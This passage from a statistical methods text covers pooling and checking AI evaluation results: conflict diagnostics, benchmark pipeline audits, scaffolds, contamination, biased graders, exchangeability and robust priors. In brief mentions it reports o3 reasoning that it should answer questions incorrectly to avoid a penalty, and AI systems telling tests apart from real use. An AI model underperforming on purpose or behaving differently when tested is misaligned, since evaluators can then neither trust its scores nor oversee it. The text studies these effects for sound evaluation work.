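A small $c$ means the two estimates are hard to reconcile. In a simple partial-pooling model, this check gives nearly the same result as leaving the suite out. For the fifth suite, with $m$ and $k$ known, the direct evidence gives Beta(9.5, 1.5) and the other suites give Beta(3, 7). A draw from the direct posterior falls below a draw from the indirect one with probability 0.002, so $c$ is about 0.004.

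Node-splitting is more useful in a model like the three-system example, which predicted a 78% success rate for the newer system on suite A without any test of it there. Suppose someone runs that test and the newer system succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts, or 40%. The direct and indirect estimates differ by 1.7 log-odds units, with a standard error of 1.2, so $c$ is about 0.14. This gap of 38 percentage points is not clear evidence of a conflict, because the indirect estimate depends on three small results. If every result had ten times as many attempts and the same success rate, $c$ would be below 0.00001.

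Presanis and colleagues found the same weakness in a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic in England. They estimated the number of people with symptoms in two ways, once from blood surveys and once from doctors' consultations and severe cases. The two estimates conflicted for children, with one-sided p-values below 0.1. For adults, the blood surveys were so small that the check found no conflict. A high p-value may mean only that one estimate is very uncertain, so the analyst should report the uncertainty of both estimates with it.

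The influenza model also fitted the data without obvious errors, but it reconciled the conflicting evidence by estimating that an implausibly low share of infections cause symptoms. An item response model could do the same by estimating an implausible difficulty for a suite, so the analyst should examine the estimated parameters as well as the predictions.

Another of their examples combined 12 studies of HIV among women at prenatal clinics. Two of the studies conflicted with the rest. One estimated how many women injected drugs, and the other estimated how many of those women had HIV. Each study was compared with indirect evidence that included the other, so a single faulty study could have made both look wrong. The analyst can test this by removing one of the two studies and splitting the model again.

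A model with many suites and systems can be split in many ways, and some splits will give low p-values by chance. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) adjusts for this by testing several splits jointly. Presanis and colleagues also suggest choosing the few most important splits in advance, which is simpler when evidence is sparse.

Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, note that node-splitting can locate a conflict but does little to characterise it. They instead add a parameter to the common distribution, such as one that widens it, and measure how strongly the suspicious group's estimate supports changing that parameter. In a simulation with five groups of ten observations, they gave one group a mean of around 20 when the standard deviation between groups was 5, and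 the check detected the conflict. The simulation fixed that standard deviation in advance, but an analyst with five suites has to estimate it, which makes detection harder.

### Flagging differences between published scores

Someone who monitors thousands of published scores cannot fit a model to each disagreement, so they need a simple rule. The Evaluation Cards project of Reuel and colleagues flags an AI system's scores on a benchmark if the highest and lowest differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 percentage points for a success rate. They examined 181 groups of scores in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same system and benchmark, and the rule flagged 94 (52%).

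The rule ignores sample size, a limitation that Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. If two sources each make 20 attempts with the same AI system, and every attempt has a 50% chance of success, their scores will differ by more than 5 points 64% of the time by chance alone. The rule also compares scores from different set-ups used by one source. With five equally good set-ups and 20 attempts at each, it would flag a conflict 99% of the time.

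A rule scaled to sampling error would instead flag two scores if

$$|\hat p_1-\hat p_2|>1.96\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}.$$

For success rates near 50%, the threshold is 31 points with 20 attempts per source, 5 points with about 770, and 3 points with 2,000. The fixed rule therefore flags mostly noise in small suites and misses real differences in very large ones. The formula assumes independent attempts at separately chosen tasks. If both sources ran the same tasks, the noise is usually smaller, because neither source could get easier tasks by chance.

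Few of the published records in the section on preparing evidence gave a sample size, so nobody can tell how many of the 94 flags reflect noise. The fixed rule is still useful for deciding when to check the settings. Of the disagreements that Chang and colleagues recorded, it would flag the 13-point one on Multi-Challenge but not the 3.4-point one on AIME 25. Some scores should not be tested with either rule. Chang and colleagues found that NVIDIA had published win rates on another benchmark, Arena-Hard v2, without naming the judge or the baseline system, so comparing them with other win rates would be meaningless.

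### What conflict and agreement cannot show

Detecting a conflict does not establish which result is wrong. With only two suites, the check treats both the same. When four suites agree and a fifth differs, the check flags the fifth because it is outnumbered, but the four may all have used a weak scaffold while the fifth got the system to perform properly. For a dangerous capability, the outlier may be the most informative result. Presanis and colleagues describe node-splitting as a way to locate where further analysis is needed. Finding the cause of a conflict requires information about how each source ran its test.

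Agreement can be just as misleading because two matching scores may come from one run. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on AI systems with publicly available weights. Of these, 22 took some or all of their scores for competing systems from other reports. Only eight reran the competing systems under a single set-up, and only eight included any evaluation by a third party. A copied score will pass every check in this section and, if it is wrong, will make an accurate independent score look like the outlier.

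Separate runs of the same questions provide more evidence than copies of one run's results, but they share any faults in those questions. Methods that weight benchmarks by their similarity may not account for this. When *Balance of Benchmarks* added a second organisation's measurements of 13 benchmarks, those benchmarks' share of the total weight under one rule rose from 33.7% to 35.9%. With separately written descriptions of the same benchmarks, the share rose to 39.4%.

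A bias shared by every suite is undetectable from the results alone. Suppose the tasks in all five suites resemble the AI system's training data, and this adds the same amount $b$ to the log-odds of success on each. The logit-normal model becomes

$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}=(\mu+b)+\tau z_j.$$

The results depend on $\mu$ and $b$ only through their sum, so a system with low ability and a large bias can produce the same data as a system with high ability and no bias. Adding more suites with the same bias would narrow the interval around the wrong value. To separate $b$ from $\mu$, an evaluator needs a test that does not share the bias, such as one made of tasks written after the system's training ended.

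## Tracing a conflict to a biased test or a misread result

With a common mean of 0.3 and a concentration of 10, the predictive check gave the fifth suite's 9 out of 10 a probability of about 0.005. The AI system may really be better at those tasks, the suite may be faulty, or the analyst may have misread what the 9 counts. Checking these possibilities can take anywhere from minutes to weeks, so it makes sense to start with the quickest.

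1. **Reread the source.** Confirm the suite's version, the number of attempts per task and who ran the test. Names can mislead. Reuel and colleagues trace a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" to MATH-500, one benchmark within a larger family.
2. **Check the metric and the denominator.** Find out whether the percentage covers all tasks or only those with a readable answer, and whether the scorer gives partial credit.
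3. **Rescore stored outputs.** Apply another scoring rule to the answers the system has already given. The answers stay fixed, so any change in the score comes from the rule.
4. **Inspect transcripts.** Read what the system did, starting with surprising successes and with tasks that every system failed.
5. **Rerun under a common set-up.** Use the same scaffold, budget and scorer for both suites. This costs the most, but it is the only way to recover answers that a faulty set-up prevented the system from giving.

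### Several attempts counted as one

Suppose the analyst rereads the report on the fifth suite and finds that the system had six attempts at each task, and that a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. If the success rate is 0.3 per attempt and attempts are independent, the probability of solving a task is $1-0.7^6$, or 0.88. The analyst should then expect the system to solve about nine tasks out of ten, so the conflict disappears.

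Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure is lower. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the formula for the case where success rates follow a beta distribution across tasks. With mean rate $r$ and correlation $\rho$ between attempts, the probability that all $n$ attempts fail is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{b+i}{a+b+i},\qquad a=\frac{r(1-\rho)}{\rho},\quad b=\frac{(1-r)(1-\rho)}{\rho}.$$

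| Correlation between attempts | Tasks solved at least once in six attempts, if r = 0.3 | Probability of 9 or more out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.55 |
| 1/3 | 66% | 0.18 |
| 1/2 | 56% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.005 |

The last column lets the suite's own mean rate vary according to the common distribution, as the predictive check did. Even a correlation of 1/2 makes the result unremarkable. The correlation matters more when the analyst converts the score to a rate per attempt. Solving 90% of tasks within six attempts implies a rate of 32% if attempts are independent and 57% if the correlation is 1/3. It is best to ask the source how many of the 60 attempts succeeded.

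Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the security company's tests of an OpenAI system. The system solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios (64%) at least once, but its average success rate across attempts was 28%. If each scenario had the same number of attempts, the system succeeded in about 44% of attempts at the seven scenarios it solved. An analyst who entered 7 of 11 as the success rate per attempt would get an estimate more than twice the measured rate.

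*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) objects to the at-least-once measure for AI systems that operate computers. On a benchmark that never changes, a program could get the same score by storing one successful run and replaying it blindly.

### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) report a much larger set of checks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. In April and May 2026, they put 48,662 questions from eight cybersecurity benchmarks to 10 AI systems, four of them specialised in security. The questions test knowledge and analysis, such as rating how severe a flaw is, and do not require the system to carry out attacks.

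The audit treats a benchmark as a chain of steps. For benchmark $b$ and system $s$, the score is

$$S_b(s)=A_b\Big(E_b\big(I_b(s,\,P_b(D_b))\big)\Big).$$

From the inside out, $D_b$ is the set of questions, $P_b$ turns them into prompts, $I_b$ runs the system to get its responses, $E_b$ extracts and scores the answers, and $A_b$ combines the scores. An error at any step changes the final number. Berriche and colleagues identified 15 kinds of failure and looked for each in every benchmark. They found failures in 34 of the 120 pairs of failure type and benchmark, with at least two in each benchmark. They also compared each benchmark's documentation with its published code on nine settings. In 44 of the 72 comparisons, the documentation either gave no value or contradicted the code.

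One of the largest errors came from a *stop sequence*, a piece of text that ends the system's response as soon as it appears. RedSage-Bench used a line break, which Qwen3.6 produced while it was still reasoning, so the benchmark cut off every response before the answer and gave the system 0%. Without the stop sequence, and with enough tokens to finish reasoning, Qwen3.6 scored 85.9%.

On another benchmark, SecEval, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% without answering any questions. The benchmark allowed five tokens per answer, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16 and returned error messages instead of answers. The scorer searched these messages for the letters A to D and sometimes found the correct one. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

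The choice of denominator caused errors in the other direction. On a task that asks for the underlying weakness behind a software flaw, only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers were in a readable format, and both were correct. The benchmark dropped the unreadable answers and reported 100%. Counting all 1,000 gives 0.2%, which is no better a measure of what the system knows. Rescoring exposed the error, but correcting it required new answers. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with a common set-up, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

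Most systems were affected much less than these extreme cases. The choice of extraction rule changed one system's score on RedSage-Bench by 79.7 points, but the median change among affected systems was 1.3 points.

Similar tasks also ranked the systems differently. The audit measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two tasks put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. Two tasks on rating the severity of flaws had a tau of 0.29, and two on identifying attackers had a tau of 0.24. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.29 means that two tasks put about 29 of the 45 pairs in the same order. Berriche and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to scoring rules. For instance, one of the attacker tasks gave credit for naming a related group and the other didn't. Chance probably also contributed, because the attacker tasks had only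 50 and 100 questions. A score of 30% on 50 questions has a standard error of 6.5 points.

When Berriche and colleagues used a common set-up for all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten systems moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The new scores still depend on debatable choices, such as whether to give partial credit, and the researchers do not present them as the only correct ones.

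### What each cause does to the residuals

With results for only one AI system, a faulty suite looks the same as a suite that happens to suit the system. Results for other systems help to separate the two. The analyst can add a term $a_r$ for each source $r$ to the item response model:

$$\log\frac{p_{sjr}}{1-p_{sjr}}=C_s-D_j+a_r+v_{sj}.$$

| Where the scores are off | If they are too high | If they are too low |
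|---|---|---|
| One suite, all systems | leaked answers, lenient grader, several attempts counted as one | wrong answer key, broken task, missing tool |
| One source, all its suites | stronger scaffold, larger budget, only the best run reported | weak scaffold, small budget |
| One system, one suite | contamination, specialised training, grader that favours the system | refusals, answers the scorer can't read, deliberate underperformance |

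A suite that inflates every system's score leaves no residual in this model, because the model fits the inflation as a low difficulty $D_j$. The analyst therefore has to judge from the tasks' content whether they should be so easy. If each source ran only its own suite, the data also cannot separate $a_r$ from $D_j$, and somebody has to run one source's suite with the other source's scaffold.

### Scaffolds

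*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where the scaffold changed but the AI system did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among six leading systems using the standard scaffold. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, switching to a general-purpose scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%.

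The paper argues from such cases that scaffolds often matter more than systems on long tasks. Its comparison is biased toward that conclusion because it covers only systems of similar ability but includes very different scaffolds. The finding that scaffolds help some systems more than others is a bigger problem for pooling. Adding one search tool reversed the ranking of two systems on SWE-Bench Pro. A single term for each source would not capture that, so the model also needs a term for each combination of system and scaffold.

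Estimating these terms requires results from several scaffolds per system. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) separated the two effects on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using 112 system-scaffold combinations that covered 38 systems. The resulting ability estimates correlated at 0.974 with estimates from one fixed scaffold. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the full data included the fixed-scaffold results and each system was tested with only about three scaffolds.

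Reporting only the best scaffold's result biases the reported success rate upward. Irregular reports results this way for FrontierCyber, its suite of attacks on real software and hardware. Suppose a source tries three equally good scaffolds, each with 10 attempts and a true success rate of 30%. The highest of the three observed success rates will average 42%.

A scaffold can even do the whole task. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a data-collection benchmark on which two leading systems each scored 97.5 out of 100. A script with no AI system scored 96.8. The scaffold handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the results, and the scorer checked only the form of the submission, so invented records scored the same as correct ones. The researchers then gave the AI systems control of those steps and compared the records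 with the true ones. Both changes were needed, and with them in place, scores for eight systems ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

### Contamination and wrong answer keys

An AI system is *contaminated* if its training data included the test questions or their answers. A system can also find answers during a test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which systems found solutions to capture-the-flag challenges on blogs. Contamination raises the scores on a suite for every system that has seen the answers, so if they leaked into only one developer's training data, that developer's systems look unusually good at that suite's tasks. Transcripts can show that a system searched for answers, but they may show no sign that it memorised a solution.

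Errors in the answer key can help test for memorisation, because a system that agrees unusually often with faulty labels may have learned the key. To find such errors, Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted an item response model to 114 AI systems on seven benchmarks and looked for questions that stronger systems were more likely to get "wrong". Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a faulty label. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also uses response patterns to choose questions for expert review. Both methods need results from many systems, which private security suites seldom have.

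Berriche and colleagues searched for label errors by flagging the 1,140 questions on which at least half of the systems with readable answers chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. An AI system with access to authoritative security sources checked 998 of these questions. It confirmed 238 label errors and found the original label correct in 653 cases. The remaining 107 were either uncertain or cases where both answers were wrong. The confirmed errors make up 23.8% of the checked questions, but the benchmarks' overall error rate is unknown because the audit did not check unflagged questions. For most of the checked questions, replacing the key with the systems' majority answer would have introduced an error.

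### Graders that err in one direction

Suppose a grader wrongly passes a share $f_+$ of failed attempts and wrongly fails a share $f_-$ of successful ones. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the expected score is

$$q=\theta(1-f_-)+(1-\theta)f_+.$$

A grader that passes 10% of failures and makes no other mistakes turns a true rate of 50% into 55%, but it turns 2% into 12%. Lenient grading is therefore most misleading for capabilities that a system has only begun to show. Lenient grading would not easily explain the fifth suite's result, because the grader would have to pass 86% of failures to turn 30% into 90%. A person could test that by reading nine transcripts.

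Many suites use AI systems as graders. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* notes that these graders tend to favour answers from their own family of systems and may prefer longer answers. The institute recommends a Bayesian regression with a term for the grader, which estimates the grader's bias along with the scores. The method requires people to grade some of the answers too.

Asking the same grader again does not remove the bias. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated repeated judgements with correlated errors. When the correlation was at least 0.5, a model that assumed independence understated the total error rate by 0.08 to 0.23.

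A second AI grader is a better check, but both graders may make the same mistakes. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as their grader, which was also one of the systems they tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the other nine systems' answers and agreed with 99.6% of the verdicts. Human reviewers checked 120 deliberately difficult answers and found that GPT-5.4 had graded 113 of them correctly.

### Weak elicitation

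A test *elicits* a capability weakly if the system could have done better with suitable tools, prompts or settings. Refusals are one cause. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute review of 6,390 transcripts, in which one system used the answer-submission tool to refuse about 30% of its tasks. If such a system solved 42% of all tasks, counting refusals as failures, it solved 60% of those it attempted, and could have solved anywhere from 42% to 72% of all tasks without refusals. The score needs adjusting if the target quantity is performance with safeguards off, because refusals are then missing data. If the target is what users of the released system can do, refusals are real failures and the score needs no adjustment.

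Kirgis and colleagues also report that adding missing tools often raised scores by more than 10%, and that OpenAI's o3 once reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty. If every source fails to draw out a system's full ability, the shared bias won't appear in the hierarchical model's residuals.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined the airline part of τ-Bench, which tests AI systems as customer service agents, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. They measured how often a system succeeded on all five attempts at a task. The average across 13 systems was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, which implies about 1.6% on the faulty ones. Their search started with tasks that almost every system failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them.

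A rerun can distinguish such faults from lack of ability. Batzner and colleagues reran three older AI systems on 14 benchmarks and compared the answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the official answers from the Pythia systems were blank and had scored zero, while the new answers contained text and scored slightly above zero. On another, the rerun used the same published recipe but got a different selection of questions, so the two sets of scores were not comparable.

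### Correct, model, exclude or keep

If the analyst knows what went wrong and has the data to fix it, they should correct the result. For the fifth suite, this means replacing 9 of 10 tasks with the number of successful attempts out of 60. The evidence table should keep the original figure and the reason for the change.

The analyst often knows the direction of a bias but not its size. The model can then include a bias term for that suite, with a prior based on reruns or hand-graded samples. For example, the common distribution with mean 0.3 and concentration 10 has a between-suite spread of about 0.74 on the log-odds scale. If the bias has a standard deviation of 1, the suite's total spread is $\sqrt{0.74^2+1^2}$, or 1.24, so its result has less influence on the common mean. The analyst cannot determine the bias from the suite's own data, so the report should give estimates for several priors.

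A score should be excluded if it contains no information about the target and nobody can rerun it, such as the 0.3% from error messages. If the checks find no fault, the result should stay in, even if it is inconvenient. A surprising score is not evidence of an error in the test, and removing it would make the between-suite spread look smaller than it is.

Even accurate corrections can bias the estimate if the analyst looks for errors only in unwelcome results. Suppose an AI system has a true success rate of 40% on each of ten suites. Faults raise five scores by 15 points and lower the other five by 15, so the average is still 40%. A developer who investigates only the high scores will find and correct five faults and report an average of 32.5%, while a critic who does the same with only the low scores will report 47.5%.

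The remedy is to decide in advance what counts as a fault and apply the same checks to every result, or to a random sample if checking them all is impractical. In the invented example, suite 1's 0 of 5 deserves as much scrutiny as suite 5's 9 of 10. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a 0% success rate over many trials as a warning of a broken task or grader. Where possible, reviewers should not see the original grade. Kirgis and colleagues withheld it from the AI systems that reviewed the τ-Bench transcripts. The analyst should also record checks that found nothing, so that readers can see whether high and low scores received equal scrutiny.

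## When results should not be pooled, and how to limit the borrowing

Suppose the checks find no fault in the fifth suite, where the AI system attempted each of ten tasks once and succeeded at nine. The result stays in the analysis, but a partial-pooling model will still pull it towards the other four results. That adjustment is sound only if the suites are exchangeable, and AI evaluations often do not meet that condition.

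### Muted alarms and false alarms

With a common mean of 0.3 and a concentration of 10, the model estimates a success rate of 60% on the fifth suite, with a 95% credible interval of 38% to 80%. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once the true rate on such tasks exceeds 75%. The fifth suite's result alone, with a uniform prior, gives an 80% probability that the rate exceeds this threshold. Pooling lowers that probability to 8%. If the fifth suite contains the only realistic attacks and the other four contain simple exercises, pooling has hidden evidence that the safeguards are needed. *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata* (Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues, 2015) warns of the same problem in drug trials, where assuming exchangeability can cause "too much shrinkage" for the most extreme groups of patients.

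The opposite error is failing to shrink a result that arose by chance. Suppose a system has a true success rate of 30% on each of 20 suites, with ten tasks per suite. It has a 62% chance of scoring at least 6 out of 10 on at least one suite. An analyst who picked out a suite with 6 successes and analysed it alone would estimate 58%, almost twice the true rate. Partial pooling with the same common distribution as before would give 45%. An evaluator who abandons pooling whenever a score looks alarming will therefore raise many false alarms.

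### Known differences left out of the model

A known difference between suites, such as a larger token budget, breaks exchangeability if the model leaves it out. To find such differences, an analyst can show the suite descriptions, without the scores, to someone who knows the field and ask which scores should be highest. If that person can give good reasons for a ranking, the model should include those reasons. Residual plots can also reveal omitted differences after fitting.

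Both checks need settings that publications often omit. The token limit, for example, was missing from 95.6% of the records that Reuel and colleagues examined.

### Clusters of similar prompts

Tasks within a suite may fall into groups that the suite's documentation does not mention. For example, people who write attack prompts often produce many variations on one known weakness. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) represents the prompts of several benchmarks as numerical vectors, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. In every benchmark it examined, the prompts were more clustered than randomly scattered points would be.

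They then built a Bayesian model in which all prompts in a cluster share one success rate and the number of clusters is unknown. They tested it on four sets of attack prompts and two small AI systems, with 25 runs per prompt. Treating the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The clustered model's average error on held-back prompts was 4% to 73% lower.

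Clustering can change a comparison between systems. On one set of attacks, the plain averages for the two systems were 0.31 and 0.21. Llewellyn and colleagues' model, which gave each cluster equal weight, changed them to 0.26 and 0.24. With human-labelled clusters, they were 0.20 and 0.23, which reverses the order. The model's intervals also need careful interpretation, because they apply only to the average over the clusters already in the test. The first system's interval was 0.24 to 0.28, narrower than the conventional 0.22 to 0.40 even though the model assumes fewer independent samples, but a new kind of attack could give a very different result.

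*Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) examines clusters that are easier to see. It reports results for six AI systems on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. Treating all questions as independent gives a 95% margin of about 0.8 percentage points on each system's score. The paper's method treats the subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects and gives margins of 3.3 to 5.3 points. The method is deliberately conservative, but that explains only a small part of the difference, because an ordinary standard error calculated from the 57 subject scores also gives margins of 2.5 to 4.4 points.

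Lin and colleagues split each subject's questions at random into two halves and compared the scores to check whether subjects really differ. Within each of four broad domains, the correlation between the halves averaged 0.66 to 0.95, so a subject that was hard in one half was usually hard in the other. An evaluator can apply the same check to any suite with labelled groups of tasks. A correlation near zero would suggest that differences between the groups are mostly noise.

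The wider margins matter only if the target quantity includes subjects outside the benchmark. Lin and colleagues show that the score on 5,000 randomly chosen MMLU questions falls within 1.54 points of the full MMLU score with at least 95% probability, regardless of how the subjects differ.

### Related suites and related AI systems

Whole suites can be near copies of each other. *Balance of Benchmarks* tested how duplicates affect rankings by listing some benchmarks several times with identical scores. Systems moved an average of 1.95 places when all benchmarks had equal weight, but only 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions had less weight. The reduced weights could do worse than equal weights when systems had scores on only some of the copies, because each copy's weight had been reduced as if the others were also present. Calculating each system's weights from only the benchmarks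 it had taken solved this problem in these tests.

AI systems form clusters too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 systems on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two systems were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard with 349 systems, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for systems from the same company and about 8 points higher for systems with the same architecture. More accurate systems also agreed more. Not all of this agreement comes from shared training, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

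*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern among systems from three companies. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations overstate how similar the models' forecasts are, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. If half the questions resolved "yes", independent random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.25 would have errors with a correlation of 0.8.

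When an item response model uses results from many systems to estimate how hard each suite is, related systems provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose ten versions of one developer's system share a quirk, so that their deviations from the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.5. Under the formula for correlated runs, they count as only 1.8 independent systems. A residual plot grouped by developer can reveal these shared deviations. The usual remedy is to add a level to the model, in which each system's ability varies around the average for its family.

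### Suites chosen because of their results

If developers publish only flattering scores, the published suites are not exchangeable with the unpublished ones. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this in the data behind their common scale. They called a benchmark "optimised-for" if at least one leading developer had publicly reported a score on it, and estimated each system's ability once from those benchmarks and once from the rest. The two estimates did not differ much more than estimates from random splits of the benchmarks, so they found no significant evidence of gaming or selective reporting. However, a single developer's report puts a benchmark in the first group for every system, which would make it hard to detect one company's selective choices.

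Correcting for selection is harder than detecting it. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies a standard correction from economics to public benchmark tables. The method models each score together with the decision to report it, and estimates the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two. A positive correlation means people tend to report scores that are better than expected. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimate went to exactly 1 or −1, a sign that the data could not determine it. The other estimates differed even in sign, with 0.87 for a pair of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation.

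The correction needs a variable that affects whether people report a score but not the score itself. The paper suggests conference page limits and data set release dates. Without such a variable, the pooled estimate keeps a bias of unknown size.

### New systems and misleading names

A prior built from older AI systems may not suit a new one. Suppose past systems averaged 10% on an exploit suite, and the analyst summarises their rates as Beta(2, 18). A new system then succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts. The pooled estimate is 23%, less than half the observed 50%. Under the prior, five or more successes had a probability of only about 1%, so a predictive check on the first few results would reveal the problem. Because AI systems tend to improve, residuals that rise with release date are another sign that the prior may not suit a new system.

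The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI systems increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so test results may not be exchangeable with behaviour after release.

Evaluations with the same name can also measure different things. Two suites may both be labeled "exploitation" although one tests finding flaws and the other tests writing attack code. Similarly, trials of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology measure different outcomes. MMLU groups college biology and college mathematics under science and technology, but biology relies more on factual knowledge and mathematics more on symbolic reasoning. To look for such differences, Lin and colleagues subtracted each system's average score from its subject scores, then checked whether systems that were relatively strong in one subject were also relatively strong in another.

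A clearly negative correlation suggests that two tests measure different skills. But with only six systems, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. An evaluator with fewer systems has to judge from the tasks themselves. If two suites measure different things, even careful shrinkage won't make their average meaningful, so it is better to report them separately.

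### Putting known differences into the model

When the analyst knows why suites differ, the best remedy is usually a *covariate*, a recorded feature that the model uses to predict the success rate:

$$\log\frac{\theta_j}{1-\theta_j}=\mu+\beta x_j+\tau z_j.$$

Here $x_j$ might be the logarithm of the token budget relative to the other suites, and $\beta$ is its effect. The model then shrinks each suite's estimate towards the rate expected for its budget instead of towards a common mean.

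Five suites are too few to estimate the effects of many covariates. If the fifth suite were the only one with a larger budget, the data could not distinguish the effect of the budget from anything else unusual about that suite. The analyst would need a prior for $\beta$ from another experiment. For example, McFadyen and colleagues found that a much larger budget added about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam. If the effect were the same here, the expected rate on the fifth suite would rise from 30% to 42%, the probability of 9 or more successes would rise from 0.005 to 0.02, and the estimate would rise from 60% to 66%. The budget would explain only a small part of the high score. This calculation assumes that the effect carries over from another benchmark, so the analyst should also try other values.

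### Allowing for a biased source

When a source's scores tend to be too high or too low, the model can include a bias term for it, such as the $a_r$ used earlier to trace conflicts. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking* (Ahmad, 2026) compares results with and without such a term in a simulation of software organisations, not AI systems. The organisations' capabilities change over two years and are measured through questionnaires and automatic records. The questionnaires are biased upwards by a different amount for each organisation, and each capability has two automatic records whose errors are correlated.

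| Method | Typical error | Share of 90% intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Models the questionnaire bias and the correlated errors | 0.126 | 90.3% |
| Models the bias but ignores the correlation | 0.130 | 86.2% |
| Leaves out the questionnaires | 0.141 | 89.8% |
| Treats the questionnaires as unbiased | 0.218 | 63.1% |

In Ahmad's simulation, leaving out the biased questionnaires gave more error than including them and allowing for their bias, but treating them as unbiased was much worse than leaving them out. The simulation suits the method because Ahmad built in the same kinds of bias and correlation that the model corrects for. When the measurements became noisier late in the simulation and the model did not adapt, its intervals contained the true value only 82.9% of the time.

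The method also needs a data source that is assumed to be unbiased. Ahmad uses the automatic records for this. Without them, the model could not separate high scores due to an organisation's capability from high scores due to a lenient questionnaire. In AI evaluation, an independent tester who runs the same suites as the developer could provide such data, but this overlap is rare.

### Power priors

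A *power prior* gives other evidence less than its full weight. If $y_0$ is the older or less relevant data, the analyst raises its likelihood to a power $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$p(\theta\mid y_0,a)\;\propto\;p(y_0\mid\theta)^{a}\,p(\theta).$$

For counts, this is the same as multiplying the old successes and failures by $a$. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. With a uniform starting prior, the estimate for the newer version is 58% if the analyst ignores the older result and 45% if both results count equally. Setting $a$ to 0.5 counts the older result as five attempts and gives an estimate of 50%.

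Power priors suit evidence the analyst expects to be somewhat less relevant, such as results for a previous version. *A basket trial design based on power priors* (2023) uses them in trials that test one treatment on several diseases. However, a fixed $a$ discounts the old results by the same amount whether they agree or conflict with the new ones. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) describes a version that can adjust to conflict by mixing the power prior with a weaker one.

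### Heavy-tailed distributions

Sometimes the analyst suspects that one suite may be unusual but cannot say which or why. One response is to replace the normal distribution of the suites' log-odds with a Student t distribution, which allows more extreme values:

$$\log\frac{\theta_j}{1-\theta_j}=\mu+\tau t_j,\qquad t_j\sim t_\nu.$$

A t distribution has heavier tails when its *degrees of freedom* $\nu$ are smaller. With a mean rate of 0.3 and a spread of 0.74 in log-odds, the fifth suite's result of 9 out of 10 is about 4.1 spreads above the centre. The density there is almost 100 times higher under a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom than under a normal one, so the model allows the suite a more extreme rate. Its estimate rises from 64% with the normal distribution to 77%, while the estimate for a result of 2 out of 10 stays at about 25%.

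*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) explains that with a prior such as a single beta distribution for a success rate, the estimate is always a compromise between prior and data, while a heavy-tailed prior loses nearly all its influence when the data clearly contradict it. The analyst still has to choose $\nu$, because a handful of suites provides almost no information about how heavy the tails are.

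### Mixtures that let a suite stand apart

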